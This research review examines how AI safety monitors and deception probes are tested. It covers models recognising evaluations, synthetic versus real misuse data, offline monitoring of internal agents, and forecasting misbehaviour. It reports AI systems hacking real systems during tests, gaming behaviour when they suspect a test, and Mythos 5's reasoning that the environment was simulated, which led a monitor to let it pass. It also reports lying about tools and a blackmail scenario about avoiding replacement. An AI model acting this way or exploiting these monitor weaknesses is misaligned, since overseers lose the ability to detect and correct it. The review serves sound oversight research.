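A lie detector can pass a test by picking up on something other than lying, even when the test needs no labels. Smith and colleagues propose giving a lie detector to one of two equally skilled players in games that reward lying. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time, so nobody has to label individual statements. But in the party game Werewolf, players who are secretly werewolves have the most reason to lie. A detector could help its owner win just by recognizing signs of that role, which would be useless outside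 the game. Testing the detector on related games would help reveal whether it relies on this shortcut.

Language models' activations contain information about whether a prompt looks like a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate real test prompts from deployment prompts, and that the probes correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. Many deception probes are also linear, so they could pick up the same signal. This evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't examine whether any deception probe relied on that signal.

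A transcript's style also depends on which model wrote it. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether real coding sessions, conducted by the same six models, came from tests or deployment. All six judged Claude Opus 4.5's sessions to be the most like deployment. Which model wrote a session explained about 11 percent of the variance in the scores, and the effect remained after a different model rewrote up to nine of the final messages. A monitor trained on constructed transcripts from one model and ordinary transcripts from another could therefore learn to tell the two models apart.

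Developers can check for these shortcuts by adding honest answers in contrived scenarios and deceptive answers in ordinary ones. If the monitor flags honest and deceptive answers in the contrived scenarios about equally often, it has probably learned to recognize the scenario.

### How often models recognize a test

The monitored model may also notice that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for two models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. More capable models released since then may do better still. Differences in subject matter may explain some of this success, because the tests leaned toward short questions and the real agent sessions toward coding. The researchers treat the scores as an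 upper bound on what models would notice without being asked.

Models rarely mention that they suspect a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau generated 3,000 replies from each of six open models to MASK prompts. Between 0.2 and 6.1 percent of the replies contained any sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the sign was usually weak or ambiguous. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates, but warns that models may sometimes be aware without writing it down.

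Other models and tests have produced much higher rates. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. In a study Goodfire published in May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom found that the rate nearly doubled between the open models OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the two models share training data and differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. A tester therefore can't assume that an updated model will treat a scenario as its predecessor did.

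Probing a model's activations can reveal signs that it has recognized a test, even if it never writes this down, but those signs are hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each mentioning either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each of the six models, the probe separated MASK prompts from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7. But its scores barely predicted which replies would mention a test, and for four of the models the highest rank correlation was no better than for a random direction. The models may have recognized the tests without mentioning them, or the probe may have detected some other difference between MASK and ordinary chat.

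In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They applied this method to a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model declined and never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

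These descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading, so a single one is weak evidence. The pattern across many descriptions is more convincing. They mentioned a test more often for evaluations than for real traffic, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. The method flagged only two of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

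### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues showing that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In one of Singh and colleagues' scenarios, Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a company's funding pitch and discovered that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning for investors in 65 percent of runs, and its behavior was nearly the same whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test.

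Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't has a weakness, because the model may recognize the test without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to add type hints, an optional feature of Python code, more often in test-like settings. When the researchers resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, the gap in type hint use between test and deployment was still 7 percentage points. In a smaller model it was 65 points. Similar behavior with and without a stated suspicion therefore doesn't show that recognition has no effect.

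Experiments that change a model's internal activations give more direct evidence. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing suspicion might also make a model less wary of wrongdoing in general, so test recognition may not explain the whole increase. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered open reasoning models toward or away from test awareness and found that this significantly affected safety behavior, though the effect differed between models.

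Some evaluators already trust their results less when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model never said this, but considers that precaution far from sufficient.

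These studies measured how the monitored model behaves, not how well monitors detect its misbehavior. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the tester will collect few failures, mostly from scenarios it didn't recognize as tests. If it misbehaves because it recognizes that a simulation has no real consequences, the tester will collect more failures, but they may not resemble those in deployment. In either case, the monitor's measured recall could be higher or lower than its recall in deployment.

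More realistic tests may help, but *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether an agent recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Testers may therefore gain more by giving an agent a job that someone would really assign than by adding detail to the fictional company it works for.

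## Monitors measured on data from deployed systems

Few developers have published results for the same monitor on both constructed and real misuse. The most direct comparison uses a cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI. They scored the test conversations from each source separately, using the same strict and looser thresholds, which were set to flag at most 1 and 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, respectively. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside vendors.

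| Source | Harmful caught, strict | Harmful caught, looser | Harmless flagged, strict | Harmless flagged, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 92.5% | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 3.61% | 9.64% |

The synthetic test overstated the probe's recall on deployment data by 19 percentage points at the strict threshold and by 5 points at the looser one. Although the second gap is smaller, the miss rate at both thresholds was roughly three and a half times as high on deployment data as on the synthetic test. It was 27.3 percent compared with 7.9 percent at the strict threshold, and 7.5 percent compared with 2.2 percent at the looser one.

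False positives also rose, so the gap would be larger at equal false positive rates. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 0.21 percent of the harmless deployment conversations would catch about half of the harmful ones. This estimate is rough because the 0.21 percent comes from only 3 alerts in about 1,400 harmless synthetic conversations.

### Two kinds of harmless traffic

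The team also ran the probe on SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from real users. The same two thresholds flagged 0.09 and 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless sessions. The rates on harmless deployment conversations were at least 12 times as high, so even though both sets contain real traffic, the false-alarm rates on one would not have accurately predicted those on the other.

The likely reason is that the deployment test set isn't a random sample of what people do with the model. Judging by the published counts, about 45 percent of its conversations contain harm, which would be extremely high for ordinary traffic. If somebody selected conversations about computer security, the harmless ones would include many from people doing legitimate security work, which is easy to mistake for an attack. The selection could also have affected recall. If an earlier monitor helped choose the conversations,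 the test set would lack attacks that both the earlier monitor and the one being tested miss.

More than half of the probe's training conversations also came from deployment, so it reached 72.7 percent recall after training on data that a developer preparing a first release wouldn't have.

A language model supplied all the labels, so some of the apparent misses and false alarms may be labeling mistakes. The team read passages that the probe had flagged but the model had labeled harmless, from conversations that contained harm elsewhere, and many looked harmful. The mix of attacks may also differ, because the synthetic campaign took some of its goals from catalogs of attack techniques and real users may prefer other techniques. Results for each technique within each source would help separate these explanations.

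### Training on synthetic conversations alone

In an appendix, Alfano and colleagues trained three probes without the deployment and vendor data: their own, which carries a memory from token to token; one that scores each token separately; and an attention probe. The scores below are partial AUCs for false positive rates up to 10 percent, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

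| Probe | Synthetic test, synthetic training | Synthetic test, mixed training | Deployment and vendor test, synthetic training | Deployment and vendor test, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Separate tokens | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.774 |
| Attention | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.625 | 0.713 |

The synthetic test did not accurately predict the probes' scores. The probe with memory scored 0.937 on new synthetic conversations and 0.698 on the non-synthetic ones, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. The test did predict the probes' ranking, since all three came in the same order on both tests, whichever data they had trained on. However, three probes is a very small sample, and they all read the same model's activations.

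The synthetic test also made better training data look slightly harmful. Replacing some of the synthetic conversations with deployment and vendor data lowered the main probe's score on the synthetic test by 0.007 but raised it by 0.138 on the other test. The two training sets were nearly the same size, so the amount of data can't explain this. A team that had only the synthetic test might have left the deployment data out.

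The synthetic conversations fell short mostly for reasons other than their tool results, many of which a language model had invented. The team trained one probe on simulated environments and another on environments where the commands really ran, then tested both on the second kind. The probe trained on simulations scored only 0.012 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing which model had played the agent lowered the score by 0.029 in one direction and did not lower it in the other. These differences are small next to the 0.138 gained from deployment and vendor data. The users' requests, and how they phrased them, seem a more likely cause of the shortfall.

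The probe was also tested on recorded attacks by Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had broken through the model's own safeguards 1,282 times. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 93 percent of these successful attacks, but it missed at least one for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors the attacker was trying to elicit. The attacker also got no feedback on which attempts the probe had flagged, so the test can't measure how much recall would fall against people who adapt to the probe.

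### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use for coding and research. Much of this monitoring is offline, where a monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted and passes suspicious cases to people. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reviews what companies have published about how well this works. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do.

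A transcript has to pass several stages before anyone responds to it. The recall of the whole process is a product:

recall = (share monitored) × (share flagged) × (share that later filters keep) × (share that reviewers escalate)

Each share after the first is measured only on the failures that reached that stage. Suppose a company monitors 90 percent of its agents' work, the monitor flags 95 percent of the failures it reads, later filters keep 80 percent of those, and reviewers escalate 90 percent of what they receive. Overall recall is then about 62 percent, although the company could truthfully publish the monitor's 95 percent figure.

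According to GovAI, Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a person after the later filters. Readers can also mistake a test of one component for a test of the whole system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified in the changelog that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system.

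OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. It recommends that companies publish the share of work they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the other figures depend on this resemblance.

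Later disclosures fill some of these gaps. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on ai.rud.is (2026) describes two offline monitors that read internal traffic at various sampling rates. One of the monitors covers all the extended reasoning from common agent tools. Sampling matters most for failures that happen once. If a monitor reads a tenth of the transcripts and catches half the failures in them, it has a 5 percent chance of catching a failure that happens once, but a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 similar failures.

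Anthropic also uses automated monitors to find training environments, the tasks on which its models practice, that reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A synthetic test that measured only the monitor's alerts, and not the human review that followed, would have counted those cases as successes.

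### Failures that nobody notices

A developer can't calculate recall in deployment from known failures unless they are a representative sample of all failures. Usually they aren't, because developers find most of them through the monitor's own alerts. Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors perform biopsies mainly on patients who tested positive, they will find few of the cancers that the test missed, and the test will appear more sensitive than it is.

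Suppose 100 failures occur in a million agent sessions. The invented table shows how many of them a monitor and the company's employees notice.

| | Blatant failures | Subtle failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Monitor flags | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Employees report | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The monitor's true recall is 52 percent. But it flagged all 20 failures employees reported, so its agreement with their reports is 100 percent. Nobody at the company has seen the other 48 failures, and the company's records don't show that they exist.

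Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The same method could in principle estimate the total number of failures, but only if employees and the monitor notice failures independently, and people and monitors both tend to notice blatant cases. The estimate is the monitor's count times the employees' count, divided by the overlap. All 20 failures that employees noticed were among the monitor's 52, so the estimate is 52 × 20 / 20 = 52, which would mean that the monitor missed nothing. Had employees noticed 20 failures at random, about 10 would have overlapped with the monitor's, and the estimate would have been about right.

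Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions avoids the bias, but when failures are rare, reviewers must read many sessions to find any. If a million sessions contained 48 missed failures, reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged sessions would find at least one about 40 percent of the time. They could find more by reading a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, then giving each of these less weight in the estimate. They would still rarely find failures that the monitor scored far below the threshold.

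Published cases of misuse have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes people whom the company observed abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases are useful as realistic test material, but the number that a monitor flags can't show how much misuse the company never observed.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the internet open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly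 the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found all four incidents by reviewing old transcripts. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months. It added that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident happened in January but was not found until August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi takes this as a reason to doubt the company's argument that its automated monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior.

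That objection applies strongly to the monitoring program as a whole but less to the monitors' recall. Anthropic says its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward, so the monitors could not flag transcripts they were never given. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

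To learn about recall, Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, a rare test on serious misbehavior that nobody constructed. The monitors included the offline system, in which a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcripts and a second filter follows, and the auto-mode classifier, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
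|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but only after the model described the harm |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions. Access to a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here it made the monitor much less effective. A test built from transcripts in which the agent openly plans sabotage would not have revealed this problem.

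This failure is particularly hard to test in simulation. Anthropic later recreated the scenario in simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that some part of the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. A monitor that accepts this reasoning is also right about the simulation, so its verdict doesn't show whether it would accept the same reasoning when the conclusion is false. To find out, testers would have to tell the monitor to treat the simulated internet as real, or test it on transcripts like the original ones.

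The two monitors also had different weaknesses. The auto-mode classifier would have denied most of Mythos 5's actions, but it allowed 93 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that session looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. Neither monitor did better on every incident, and three incidents are far too few to tell which would do better in general.

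Anthropic also reports that its classifiers for cyber misuse would have stopped all three attacks. They flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. But these classifiers detect hacking in general, so they would also stop exercises that hadn't gone wrong, and Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests for that reason. New monitors designed to detect escapes from a test environment also caught the incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them in response to these incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

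The company's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. In the reweighting formula, this type of failure had a share of zero on the test, so no correction could have predicted how often it would occur or how well a monitor would catch it.

### How thorough was the search?

The incidents also show how hard it is to establish that nothing else went wrong. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

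Finding all four incidents is reassuring about a large number of transcripts, but it is a weak measurement of the search's recall. A method that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The search's designers also knew what the four looked like.

A monitor can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the blocking of harmful biological content and the record of what the filters had flagged. The filters' recall on any test, synthetic or real, was therefore irrelevant to those chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

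### Forecasting misbehavior before release

To know how many failures a monitor will miss, a developer needs its miss rate and the total number of failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for predicting that total. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model, which gives an observed rate of misbehavior to compare with the prediction.

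The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The rates below are a selection, given per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
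| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Most of the other errors were much smaller. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

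That correlation arises mostly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's category rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a naive forecast that assumes no change from the previous model. The simulation was closer than the naive forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the preregistered test found no overall advantage. But where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

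Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with forecasts based on real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Among the kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered, the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation also gave more accurate rates for 6 of 9 kinds of misbehavior. The team doesn't regard that last result as confirmatory, because it corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

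The researchers compared the simulation with handcrafted tests only on how easily a model can recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, but between 98.9 and 100 percent of those in each group of handcrafted tests. The simulation therefore removes one reason for a model to behave differently than it would in deployment. The researchers didn't measure whether handcrafted tests predict rates less accurately, so this result isn't evidence that they do.

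To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This removed the error from using old conversations, but the largest errors remained, so most of them came from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Agents' environments are harder to simulate because their commands depend on files and services outside the conversation. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the team had a language model invent the results of commands using the original code, the original transcript and records of similar commands. A second model trying to pick out the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without this material.

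### Combining a forecast with recall

A forecast of misbehavior and a monitor's recall answer different questions, and a developer can multiply them:

missed failures = (number of conversations) × (failure rate) × (1 − recall)

Moderate errors in a monitor's estimated recall and in the forecast failure rate can combine into a large error in the expected number of missed failures. Suppose a simulation predicts 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, so the developer expects 2,000 failures in 10 million conversations. If the monitor had the 92.1 percent recall that Reflection AI's probe achieved on synthetic conversations, it would miss about 160 of them. With the 72.7 percent that the probe achieved on deployment data, it would miss about 550. If the true failure rate were also twice the forecast, it would miss about 1,100, seven times the original estimate.

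Developers could also use the forecast to check a monitor's recall without relying on anyone to notice the failures it missed. If the developer expects 2,000 failures and reviewers confirm 1,100 of the monitor's alerts, recall is about 55 percent. But if the forecast could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, recall might be as low as 27.5 percent, or the monitor might have caught every failure. At the accuracy OpenAI has reported so far, this check would identify a poor monitor only if it was missing most failures.

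It would also miss any failures that the grader can't detect. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so if it missed half of all failures both times, the forecast would look just as accurate. For deception and similar misbehavior, their grader reads the model's reasoning, as Anthropic's offline monitor did when Mythos 5 persuaded it not to raise an alert. A grader and a monitor built on similar models may well share such weaknesses, and then the two figures would agree but both be wrong.

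Simulated conversations could also provide better test cases for the monitor, since the users' requests are real and the failures arise without anyone planting them. At the rates in the GPT-5.4 simulation, a million simulated conversations would yield about 2,000 examples of lying about tools but only about 17 of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear at all. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to produce such failures, then correcting for the oversampling. That would still miss failures that arise only when a new model gets abilities or tools that weren't needed in the old conversations.
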